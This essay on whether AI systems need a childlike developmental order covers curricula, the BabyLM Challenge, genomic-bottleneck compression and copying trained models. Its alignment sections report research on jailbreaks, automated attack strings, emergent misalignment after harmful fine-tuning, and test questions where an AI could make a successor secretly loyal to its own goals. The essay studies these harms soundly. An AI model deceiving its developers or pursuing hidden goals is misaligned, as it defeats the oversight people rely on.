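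The "exclusive or" case resembles a critical period, an early phase in which missing input does damage that later learning does not repair. Researchers use the term for language learning because people who start a language in childhood usually learn it better than those who start as adults. Elman proposed that children's limits might explain this advantage, but in "exclusive or" an early limit causes the damage. A problem with four cases is weak evidence about large networks, and pretraining in random order avoids this danger because no kind of example is systematically absent at the start. After long training, a network may also become worse at learning anything new, but this is a different problem called loss of plasticity.

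Elman's two cases suggest that an early handicap helps if the data that still reaches the learner contains the regularities on which later learning builds, as short sentences contain the agreement between a noun and its verb, and that it does harm if that data supports a wrong rule. Lungarella and colleagues reported the suggestion that poor eyesight protects a newborn from too much information, and the same condition should apply there. Blur removes detail but preserves large shapes, so it should help with objects that a learner can recognize by their overall shape and hinder learning where fine detail matters.

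### Curricula for language models

In 2009 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues published *Curriculum learning*, which researchers still cite when they train networks on data ordered from easy to hard. Ordering a language model's data this way requires a measure of how difficult each text is. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared six such measures and five ways of ordering the data in pretraining. Using the easy-to-hard order only as a warm-up, then continuing with texts in random order, could improve results. Such a warm-up may save training time, but a model can learn without it.

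*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that other attempts have had mixed results. The study examined what happens inside models as they train, and found that they pass through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order of their data. A curriculum mainly changes which texts a model is trained on in each phase. This fits Rohde and Plaut's explanation well, even though their networks had fewer than 7,000 weights. The study also suggests that a curriculum may still help small models late in training, when the output layer approaches the limit of what it can represent and training can become unstable.

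*Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) combines the approaches of Elman's two experiments. The network gains layers as it trains, while its texts become harder. A small model starts mostly with synthetic stories that a young child could understand and moves on to ordinary web pages. For a model with about a billion weights, the experimenters sorted a single collection of web pages into general, domain-specific and specialized texts. The reasoning, close to Elman's, is that clean and consistent patterns early on should give the model reliable representations for noisier text later. Because the network and its data change together, an improvement would not by itself show which change caused it.

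Developers of large models usually start pretraining with huge amounts of noisy, varied text and save the carefully selected material for the end. Pretraining therefore often has a deliberate order, but it is almost the reverse of a protected childhood, in which the clean material comes first.

### The gap in words

Even if order matters little, children might still have something to teach machine builders, because they learn language from so little of it. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to the estimate that Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve. Meta's language model Llama 2, from 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers divide a text. Divided by 100 million, a generous figure for a child, this gives a ratio of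 20,000. For a model with 15 trillion training tokens, the ratio is

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the ratios in words are closer to 15,000 and 110,000. A person who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to hear as many words as Llama 2 was trained on.

The psychologist Laura Schulz told an audience that the data behind OpenAI's GPT-4 are to a child's data as the population of Tokyo is to the people in the room, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported. If the city has 14 million people and the room held a hundred, the ratio would be 140,000 to 1, though she was not offering a measurement.

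These ratios compare only words. A child also sees, touches and acts, and begins with a brain that evolution has shaped. At the same event, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that evolution has equipped infants mostly for general kinds of reasoning and learning, and very little for language. If he is right, children are born with some of what a language model, starting from random weights, has to learn in training. So the ratio doesn't show that a child's way of learning is 150,000 times as efficient.

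### Language models on a child's allowance

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes the difference in word count between children and machines by limiting how much text entrants can use to train a language model. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, which is the number a child hears in the first two to five years of life. About 56 percent of the text that the organizers provided for the first round was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 percent came from sources meant for children or suitable for them. Speech addressed to children made up only 5 percent, because fewer than 10 million words of it have been transcribed.

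BLiMP, the main test of grammar, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Other tests measure how well a model understands language after some extra training, and whether it tends toward grammatical rules or superficial ones when both fit the examples it has seen.

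The first round brought in 162 models from 31 teams, and some came close to models trained on far more data. The winner, ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words and scored 0.74 overall, while Llama 2 scored 0.71. On BLiMP the two were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.84. Llama 2 scored higher on language understanding, 0.84 against 0.78, although it had received no extra training on those tasks. ELC-BERT's overall lead came mostly from the test of whether a model relies on grammatical or superficial rules, where it scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. These figures show that a network can learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The tests leave out most of what people use such models for, so they do not show that ELC-BERT is as capable as Llama 2 in general.

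ELC-BERT also had an advantage over any child, because it went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of some 45 billion words. In the smaller track, the same design made over 2,000 passes. Warstadt and colleagues defended repetition in part on the grounds that the brain replays memories, but they conceded that hundreds of passes are not a plausible model of how people learn. Since 2025 the rules have allowed about ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the limit was meant to make training more like a child's and to stop teams with more computing power from gaining an unfair advantage.

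So far, language models also seem to need more text than any child hears before they can learn quickly from their input, without further training. GPT-6 Astra could learn unfamiliar games without any change to its weights. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models in a similar way, by giving them instructions and examples instead of extra training, but found that the models' limited data did not allow this ability to develop robustly. They cite earlier work in which the internal machinery for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times as much text as a child hears.

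Researchers disagree about how close the models are to human grammar. Warstadt and colleagues wrote after the competition's first round that human-level results seemed likely within a few years. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the competition and related work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, and found that models trained on at most 100 million words still do not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. The best model they compared, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 on BLiMP with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million, while individual people score close to 0.9. Children apparently process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

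The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in what children hear. To turn "the boy who is tall can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary instead would say "is the boy who tall can swim". Networks trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children did not come to prefer the rule based on sentence structure. In another study, models failed at forming questions in much the same way with 10 million words and with 50 million. Children learn to form these questions without thousands of times more data, and it is not yet clear how.

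### Speech, pictures and conversation

If the amount of a child's data doesn't make the difference, the kind might. Adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences, which one would expect to help a beginner. Bazin and colleagues reviewed comparisons between language meant for children and other text, and found no consistent pattern. In one, networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP as networks trained on as many words from Wikipedia. In another, a child-oriented collection gave better results than Wikipedia.

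The competition's winning models provide similar evidence. In 2024, only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training data was speech addressed to children, and two thirds came from collections of educational web pages and synthetic texts. The 2025 winner of the smaller track used no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn in different ways. For instance, children may respond to whether the speaker looks after them, which a transcript does not show. But speech addressed to children may also matter less than people in rich countries tend to think, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

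Adding images to the training data has not helped so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of texts with matching images that the organizers released so that entrants could build models that learn from both. None of the 2024 entries that used images beat the models the organizers had built for comparison. The same was true in 2025, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for the fourth round. Sight may still be useful to a language learner, because captioned photographs from the web are a poor substitute for watching a parent point at a dog. Charpentier and colleagues also mention that the design of the image track may have been part of the problem.

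In 2025 the organizers also let models learn from a teacher. In their example, a small model is given the beginning of a text and writes a continuation, which a larger model from Meta corrects for grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trains on the corrected version and learns to prefer it to its own. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that such interaction can produce good models. Some entries beat the organizers' example, but none beat the best models trained on text alone. Even if one had, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the small model was limited to 100 million words while its corrections came from a teacher trained on far more text than any child hears.

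*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) also reached a negative conclusion about models' ability to communicate, which conversation might be expected to improve more than grammar. This conclusion covered both dialogue as training data and reinforcement learning inspired by child development. A participant in the 2024 round was more favorable, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some inspiration from human language acquisition can improve learning. The two judgments are compatible if the benefit comes from particular techniques and not from imitating a child's surroundings as a whole.

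One such technique, training on short passages or single sentences instead of long stretches of documents, resembles Elman's use of a short memory. Several teams did well with it in the first round, and Warstadt and colleagues list shorter passages among the changes that consistently helped. In 2025 the organizers trained their own comparison models on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60 percent of the steps, then 256 and finally 512. Short passages also take less computation, so the organizers' use of a growing window is not evidence that growth improves learning. The teams' results do suggest that short passages can help when data are scarce, whether or not the passages get longer later.

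### An order that fits the learner

Curricula were the most popular approach in the first BabyLM round, where 13 of the 31 teams tried one. They sorted the training material in many ways, including by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard each sentence was for a model to predict. Most saw no consistent improvement. One team systematically tested a range of curricula, found few gains, and received a prize for its negative result. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but the best entries owed their success to new network designs and training methods.

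According to Bazin and colleagues, orders that people fix in advance do not reliably help, but orders that depend on the state of the model have a substantial effect. In one such method, experimenters measure how strongly each text influences the model's predictions early in training and arrange the data accordingly. Another method changes the exercise instead of the order of the texts. Many BabyLM entries learn by filling in hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes how, for the model that won the smaller track for language tasks in 2025, words became less likely to be hidden during training if the model could already predict them easily, so it practiced more on the others.

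Whether this counts as childlike is debatable. Some developers of such methods say the methods may not be psychologically plausible. But infants do select what they learn from. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which 144 babies watched animated animals and looked longer at new ones than at familiar ones, as a mathematical model of rational exploration had predicted. Unlike a fixed curriculum, a baby's attention and an adaptive exercise both take into account what the particular learner already knows, though by very different means.

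Order seems to matter more when a machine learns by acting. A network that predicts text gets a correction after every word, however hard the text is. A machine that learns from rewards may get no reward from a task that is too hard, so an easier task can be the only way to begin. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, tested a method for choosing tasks in a computer game called Craftax, with 256 goals described in words. A language model estimates how much learning one task would help with later ones, and whether practicing it now is likely to bring improvement. The method combines these estimates with measurements of the learner's progress.

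The benefits depended on how well the learner could transfer what it learned from one task to another, because the order of two tasks can matter only if learning one affects learning the other. The method sped up learning only modestly for some learners, but gave others larger gains that lasted to the end of training. Starting with simple language helped little by comparison, because the sentences of the full language already contain the easy regularities and a network finds them by itself.

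Only one childlike feature in these experiments, Elman's early limits, came with evidence that a network needed it, and Rohde and Plaut's networks learned a very similar language without such limits. Nobody has shown that a network needs any other childlike feature to learn grammar from a large amount of text. No machine has yet learned as much as a child does from as few words, so whether that requires a childlike feature is still an open question.

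## Does it matter how early a model is taught values?

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text of every kind, including threats, scams and propaganda. Developers usually train it to decline harmful requests only afterwards, and some researchers think that values added this late remain shallow. Users can often get around this later training with cleverly worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and further fine-tuning can weaken it, even on harmless material. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) compares the method to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare it to "putting lipstick on a pig". They regard the order as a historical accident, because early models were too weak for their values to be a concern, and developers added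 a corrective stage to the existing procedure when models became capable.

Later training is far shorter than pretraining and covers fewer situations. These differences could explain why the values it teaches are brittle, so the assumption behind these comparisons, that late values are shallow because they are taught late, may be wrong.

### Plans for raising a model

Aydin and colleagues want to rewrite the training texts so that a model acquires its values along with its knowledge. Models now learn to imitate countless different writers. The plan would instead present everything to the model through a single "I". For example, the words "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" would come before the text of the novel. They hope this "I" would tie the model's knowledge to its values and make it harder to use one against the other.

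The texts would also present facts as lived experience. The model might be trained on a scene in which a kind grandfather explains forestry and teaches care for the land, instead of an encyclopedia article on forestry. In other scenes, the "I" would talk with teachers, friends and relatives. The model would learn to predict these conversations like any other text, not take part in them. The material would go from simple to complex, for instance from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

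Finally, the commitment to values would begin with the first training token. Aydin and colleagues accept that basic language ability has to come first, and a network with random weights cannot understand a lesson about honesty. Starting with the first token can therefore only mean that the texts from which the network learns language already express the chosen values.

Existing language models would do the rewriting, although these models were themselves taught values late. Aydin and colleagues consider this safe because nobody would be trying to manipulate the models while they worked. They also see a commercial drawback, since companies may prefer a neutral model they can adapt to many purposes.

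Model raising conveys values implicitly, which makes them hard to inspect. Drechsler and Plump therefore propose Formal Raising, in which people write down some of the values as rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority. For every priority level p, the program computes

V_p(a) = the number of rules at level p that action a breaks

The program compares two actions from the highest priority level down and chooses between them at the first level where they differ. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth breaks the rule to protect life, which has priority 100, while lying breaks the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The actions differ at level 100, so the program prefers the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for such cases. The priorities express only an order, so no number of violations at level 50 can outweigh one at level 100. Drechsler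 and Plump also allow strict rules, such as one against discrimination. The program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative breaks none.

If two actions break equally many rules at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide. A teacher could turn such cases into new training examples. But someone has to tell the program which rules an action would break. If that person wrongly describes a manipulative message as harmless, the program will make a bad decision even though its reasoning is correct.

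Minai's proposal is the closest to human development. He would train an agent in stages of increasing ability and teach it values suited to each stage. He suggests that a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible for a generally intelligent agent, and aims for behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He concedes that even deeply embedded values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

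None of these three proposals includes a training experiment. Aydin and colleagues offer only arguments, as does Minai. Drechsler and Plump wrote a working program and give examples of its decisions.

### Safety lessons in pretraining

Other researchers have changed what models read about good conduct in pretraining. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of doing so and found that conditional training worked best overall. In this method, a second model estimates how well each piece of training text fits human preferences, and the network learns to predict the text together with a label for this score. The network can then write text that matches the label for good text. The resulting models were about as capable as those from ordinary pretraining and much better aligned with the preferences.

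Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, mention that these models were less toxic than fine-tuned ones but had only around 100 million weights. They trained their own models, which had 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens. They scored web texts for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones with explanations. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. They also turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then used these dialogues to make essays on why such acts are wrong.

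The researchers also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful training texts. When the finished model writes an answer, a search program compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

For comparison, the experimenters pretrained a model on ordinary web text. Before further training, it complied with 44 percent of harmful requests, against 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model. Both models then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards both complied with few harmful requests. The difference reappeared when the experimenters fine-tuned both models again on school mathematics problems.

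| Pretraining material | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

The refusals the first model learned late were fragile. But the more robust models got the same late training plus a large amount of safety material in pretraining, including up to 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The experiment shows that this material helped, but not that the same amount would have helped less later in training.

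Another comparison comes closer to testing timing. When Maini and colleagues used the warning tags only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with 8 percent for the model trained with the full method. But that model was apparently also trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and essays, so the tags may account for only part of the difference.

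Maini and colleagues compare their method to raising children, who grow up in protected surroundings and learn about violence and injustice later, with guidance. Of their models, the one trained only on the safest texts had the closest thing to a sheltered upbringing, and it did worst. They suggest that it never learned how to respond to harmful material because its training included none.

### When the lessons begin

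Maini and colleagues introduced their safety material at the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), again using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. One model was given the rewritten texts and refusals from the beginning. Two others were trained on only safe texts at first, with the safety material introduced after 20 percent of pretraining for one and 60 percent for the other. A fourth was trained on only safe texts throughout.

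When the models generated answers in the usual way, those that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest before and after instruction tuning. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20 percent did best. But when the experimenters used the warning tags to filter continuations, the model that had seen the tags from the beginning was the safest at all three stages. The filter presumably works better when the model has had longer to learn what the tags mean.

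Even with the filter, starting later helped against one kind of attack. The experimenters ran an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted these strings much better than the other two.

A period of safe reading followed by guided exposure to harmful topics resembles the way adults treat children, so this is some evidence for a staged order, but it is limited. The best starting point depended on the attack and on how the model generated its answers. Starting earlier also meant more safety material in total, though Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer. The spread they report comes from generating answers repeatedly, so it does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the pretraining.

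The results also fit poorly with the idea that training in conduct should begin at the first token. Aydin and colleagues could reply that choosing only safe texts for the first phase already expresses a commitment to values, but the model trained only on safe texts was the least safe of the four before instruction tuning.

### What models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns how to behave from what it reads about AI systems. Web text contains many descriptions of machines that deceive or attack people, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might take these as descriptions of itself. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material. They removed most texts about AI from one model's data and supplemented another's with invented articles, papers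 and stories in which AI systems behave well in dangerous situations. These additions made up about 1 percent of the total. A third model was given a similar amount of text about AI systems that behave badly.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing texts about AI reduced this to 31 percent, and adding texts about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9 percent. Adding texts about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent.

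Many of the added texts described situations like those in the test, which might explain the improvement. But the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 questions for which the experimenters had written no such texts. The good examples lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

All the models then received the same fine-tuning. The one with good examples in pretraining still did best, choosing the bad option 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the model with ordinary data. Further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions changed little in any of the models. The model with ordinary data also kept its improvement from fine-tuning, which is evidence against the view that values taught late always wear off.

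The good examples gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and all the models became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the model trained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

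The experimenters also gave other models the same kind of good examples, but only near the end of pretraining and in about a tenth of the amount.

| When the model read about well-behaved AI | Bad choices before fine-tuning | Bad choices after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout pretraining | 9% | 13% |
| Only in the last tenth or so | 6% | 24% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% |

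The short extra stage came after the model had read 550 billion tokens and acquired most of its abilities, yet after fine-tuning it had worked almost as well as including good examples from the beginning. Although Aydin and colleagues suspect that it may be too late for deep alignment by the end of pretraining, these figures suggest that it is still possible then, at least for conduct that a two-choice question can measure. A developer could therefore add such a stage to an existing checkpoint instead of training a new model from scratch.

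A model that read bad examples throughout pretraining chose the bad option 27 percent of the time after fine-tuning, less often than the model with ordinary data. Models that read them only near the end chose it about 45 percent of the time. If early exposure did lasting damage, as in a critical period, one would expect the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to correct. They did not repeat their pretraining runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

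One of their tests bears more directly on model raising. They tried fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. It worked much less well than the articles about specific dangerous situations, perhaps because most of a story is about something other than the AI's conduct. The stories had no "I" through which the model experienced everything, so they don't test the full proposal, but the result casts doubt on the idea that lessons are more effective when told as a story.

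These experiments don't settle whether fine-tuning could work as well without special pretraining, because none of them compared the same lessons, in the same amount, at both stages. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had not read their added texts. It chose the bad option 15 percent of the time, almost as rarely as their best model. We can't attribute this to its later training alone, because its pretraining was different too. Their own fine-tuning was not a fair test of late teaching either, since its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the evaluation questions were about deception and the pursuit of power.

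## If one system has developed, must each new one develop too?

If the advocates of development are right that a capable, well-behaved machine needs a long education with lessons in a particular order, developers would have to provide that education at least once. Whether they would have to repeat it for the next machine depends on how a machine's past affects what it does now.

### The argument from present state

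Turing described a simple machine in which a wheel turns through three positions, moving once each second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of these positions. Anyone who knows the wheel's present position and what will happen to the lever can work out when the lamp will light, without knowing how long the wheel has been turning.

The same holds for any machine whose behavior depends only on its present state and its input. Two rules describe such a machine completely:

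next state = F(state, input)

output = G(state, input)

If two machines have the same F and G, are in the same state, and receive the same input, they produce the same output and move to the same next state. They therefore continue to behave identically as long as their inputs match. Neither rule includes the past, so the past can affect behavior only through its effect on the state. If the machines make random choices, as language models usually do when they pick the next word, their answers may differ, but each answer has the same probability in both.

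Suppose that the first machine spent ten years with teachers, and that engineers put the second machine into the first one's state this morning. The second machine behaves as the first would, although it has never had a teacher. An instance therefore doesn't need a childhood of its own to behave as if it had had one. Anyone who denies this must claim that a machine's past can change its behavior without leaving any trace in the machine.

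The argument does not show that the lineage could have done without a childhood, because something had to produce the state that was copied. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible states, and nearly all of them are useless. Training is the only practical way anyone has found to reach a good one, though one can imagine Turing's sixty programmers writing one down. The argument also assumes that the engineers copied everything in the state that matters, which can be difficult.

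### Why children have to start again

Brains are physical systems too, so the same argument should apply to them. A child whose brain was in exactly the same state as an educated adult's would not need school. But nobody can read off all the connections in an adult's brain or set them in a child's, and the genome that parents pass on at conception is far too small to contain them.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which makes two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. *Lost in translation*, a paper on why brains differ between individuals, compares this to the content of an old compact disc. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one bit per synapse, the shortfall is

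100,000,000,000,000 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 16,700

To store one bit per synapse, the genome would have to be over 16,000 times as large, even if none of it were needed for the rest of the body. *Lost in translation* calls one bit per synapse implausibly low. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counted the bits needed to specify which neuron each connection leads to. With 100 billion neurons, that takes about 37 bits per connection, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, slightly less than the six orders of magnitude Zador gives.

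Small animals do not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which takes 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. But human children would still have to learn if our genome were larger. Even a genome the size of the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 400 times too small for a human brain at one bit per synapse. More importantly, learning changes an animal's synapses but does not record those changes in the DNA of its eggs or sperm. Parents can pass on what they have learned only by speech and example, and a child has to learn from these.

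### What fits through a genome

The calculation shows that a genome can't list every connection, but it can contain rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is enough to wire up a grid of any size. The neuroscientist Zador calls the limit on how much information a genome can carry the genomic bottleneck, but he argues that genomes still encode most animal behavior. For example, two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

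Zador regards evolution as a slow kind of learning from the lives of countless ancestors, and he suggests that one might as well call training a neural network "supervised evolution". On this view, a colt that walks within hours of birth needs little education because its ancestors, in a sense, already received it.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues built an artificial version, using a small network as the genome of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and produces the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole larger network.

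In the first test, the large network had to recognize handwritten digits. The experimenters trained it briefly, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle 500 times. The final small network, or genome, had 1,973 numbers and could generate a network 322 times as large, with 636,010 numbers, that recognized 94 percent of the digits before any training of its own. Ordinary training from random weights reached 98 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. With a genome only a third as large, the generated network still recognized 79 percent before training. On color photographs of things such as cats and airplanes, networks generated with 92-fold compression scored 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent after full training. Networks for the video game BeamRider played almost perfectly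 before training, even with about 3,500-fold compression.

These networks started with most of what their predecessors had learned in training, but the method writes the results of each round of learning back into the genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquire, and acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. Repeating the cycle leads to a network that does the task well and can also be compressed, rather than copying whatever the larger network happens to have learned into the genome. Most networks that do the task well may not be compressible to the same degree.

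A later experiment suggests that recent learning may be especially hard to compress. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) examined networks that gain modules as they learn a series of tasks. When the networks learned their weights directly, the modules for the latest tasks were much harder to compress than the earlier ones. Weights generated through a bottleneck stayed simple throughout. If brains are at all similar, what a person learned last year would be among the hardest things to pass on through a genome, even if it could be written there.

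### Training once and running many copies

Digital systems have no such bottleneck, because an engineer can copy all the weights. Developers of language models routinely train a model once and then serve it to users as many instances. According to the research organization Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for such work, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Developers can afford to spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person, because every instance benefits.

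Epoch AI expresses the advantage in a simple formula. If T is the computing power spent on training and I the computing power spent on running the model, then

output is proportional to I × Tᶜ

Here c measures how well extra training can replace extra running. Epoch AI estimates it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles both T and I gets four times the output, since it has twice as many instances and each does twice as much with the same computing power. The relation holds only up to the point where more training no longer makes up for less running.

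Copying also removes the trade-off animals face between early competence and learning. In Zador's example, a species born with 98 percent of its adult ability will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest, unless the learning produces more capable adults. A copied checkpoint starts at the level the original reached by learning.

The duplication the proposal calls for is therefore already normal practice for digital models, but not for analogue hardware, in which no two devices are quite alike. It is much less clear when a model is good enough to duplicate.

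### Different places and identical agents

One objection is that every place and every user is different, so a new system has to learn about its own surroundings whatever its predecessor knew. In Zador's example, an animal that eats fruit may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn for itself where the local groves are. Likewise, young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be innate. They still need a new map for each new place.

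A copied system may still need to learn some things about its new setting, but that is no reason to repeat the original's whole development. A robot copied from one that worked in another house has to learn where the new family keeps its plates, but does not have to relearn what a plate is or how to hold one. With a language model, the developer or user can often put the local facts into the input.

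The objection is stronger when conditions change so much that the old skill no longer works. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run, then increased gravity by half. Networks generated from a compressed genome did badly at first and needed several hundred attempts to improve. Full copies of networks trained without compression took much longer. These networks had often learned odd ways of moving, such as sliding on the chin, and had to unlearn them before they could adapt. An exact copy includes the quirks the original acquired in its own surroundings, so it may be a worse starting point for a new environment than a less complete copy.

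Starting from a developed state usually saves training if the new task has enough in common with the old one. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved a network from photographs to pictures of house numbers, the full copy and the compressed one learned equally fast, and both needed far less training than a network that started from random weights. But when they moved a compressed network from digits to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

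A population of identical agents also lacks variety. When many people work on a hard problem, their educations differ, and one of them may try something that would not occur to the others. Copies of one system will tend to try the same things and share the same weaknesses. In Epoch AI's formula, twice as many copies produce twice as much. That assumption is plausible if each copy serves a different customer, but less so if they are all looking for the same proof.

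Developers can create some variety without educating each instance separately, by giving copies different instructions or making their choices more random. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic bottleneck in which the genome stores probabilities for each weight instead of a fixed value, so one genome can produce many different networks. If this doesn't create enough variety, developers can educate several originals in different ways and copy each of them. A hundred lineages of ten thousand instances each would provide a million instances with only a hundred educations. I think the objection is a good reason to keep more than one lineage, but it does not show that every instance needs its own development.

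### Does a copy mean what it says?

One philosophical objection is that a copy might behave like the original without its words or thoughts being about anything. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it in connection with houses.

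Many philosophers agree that meaning depends on history. On standard teleological theories, for instance, a brain state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to respond to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that a theory based only on biological evolution cannot easily explain how a language model could represent anything. If meaning does depend on history, a copy started this morning might seem to be in Swampman's position.

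But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson and that the resemblance is only a coincidence. A copied checkpoint, by contrast, has its weights because training produced them in the original. If that training connected the word "house" with houses, it also explains why the copy uses the word as it does. The copy therefore has a causal history that runs through the original.

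*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a similar point about text. If a simple program reproduces the name "Shakespeare" from its data, the name still refers to Shakespeare, even if no human supervises the copying, because a causal chain connects it to an earlier use, much as a photocopy is connected to its original. A program that strings single words together at random may produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance. The example shows how copying differs from coincidence, though it concerns the meaning of words on a page, and thoughts may require more.

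Even if each instance needs its own history, that history need not be a whole childhood. Davidson left open that an artificially created being could think, but he thought Swampman needed time to acquire a history first. Landau and Keren report a similar view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that Swampman's states could come to represent things once he had interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. Shea also allows a system's functions to come from design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so an instance that engineers built for a purpose might not need time to acquire a history.

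Some things may still be true only of the original. If the original met a user last spring, a copy made today can have accurate information about that meeting and greet the user the same way, but it is debatable whether the copy remembers the meeting, since it didn't exist at the time.

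## What has to be copied for a copy to behave like the original?

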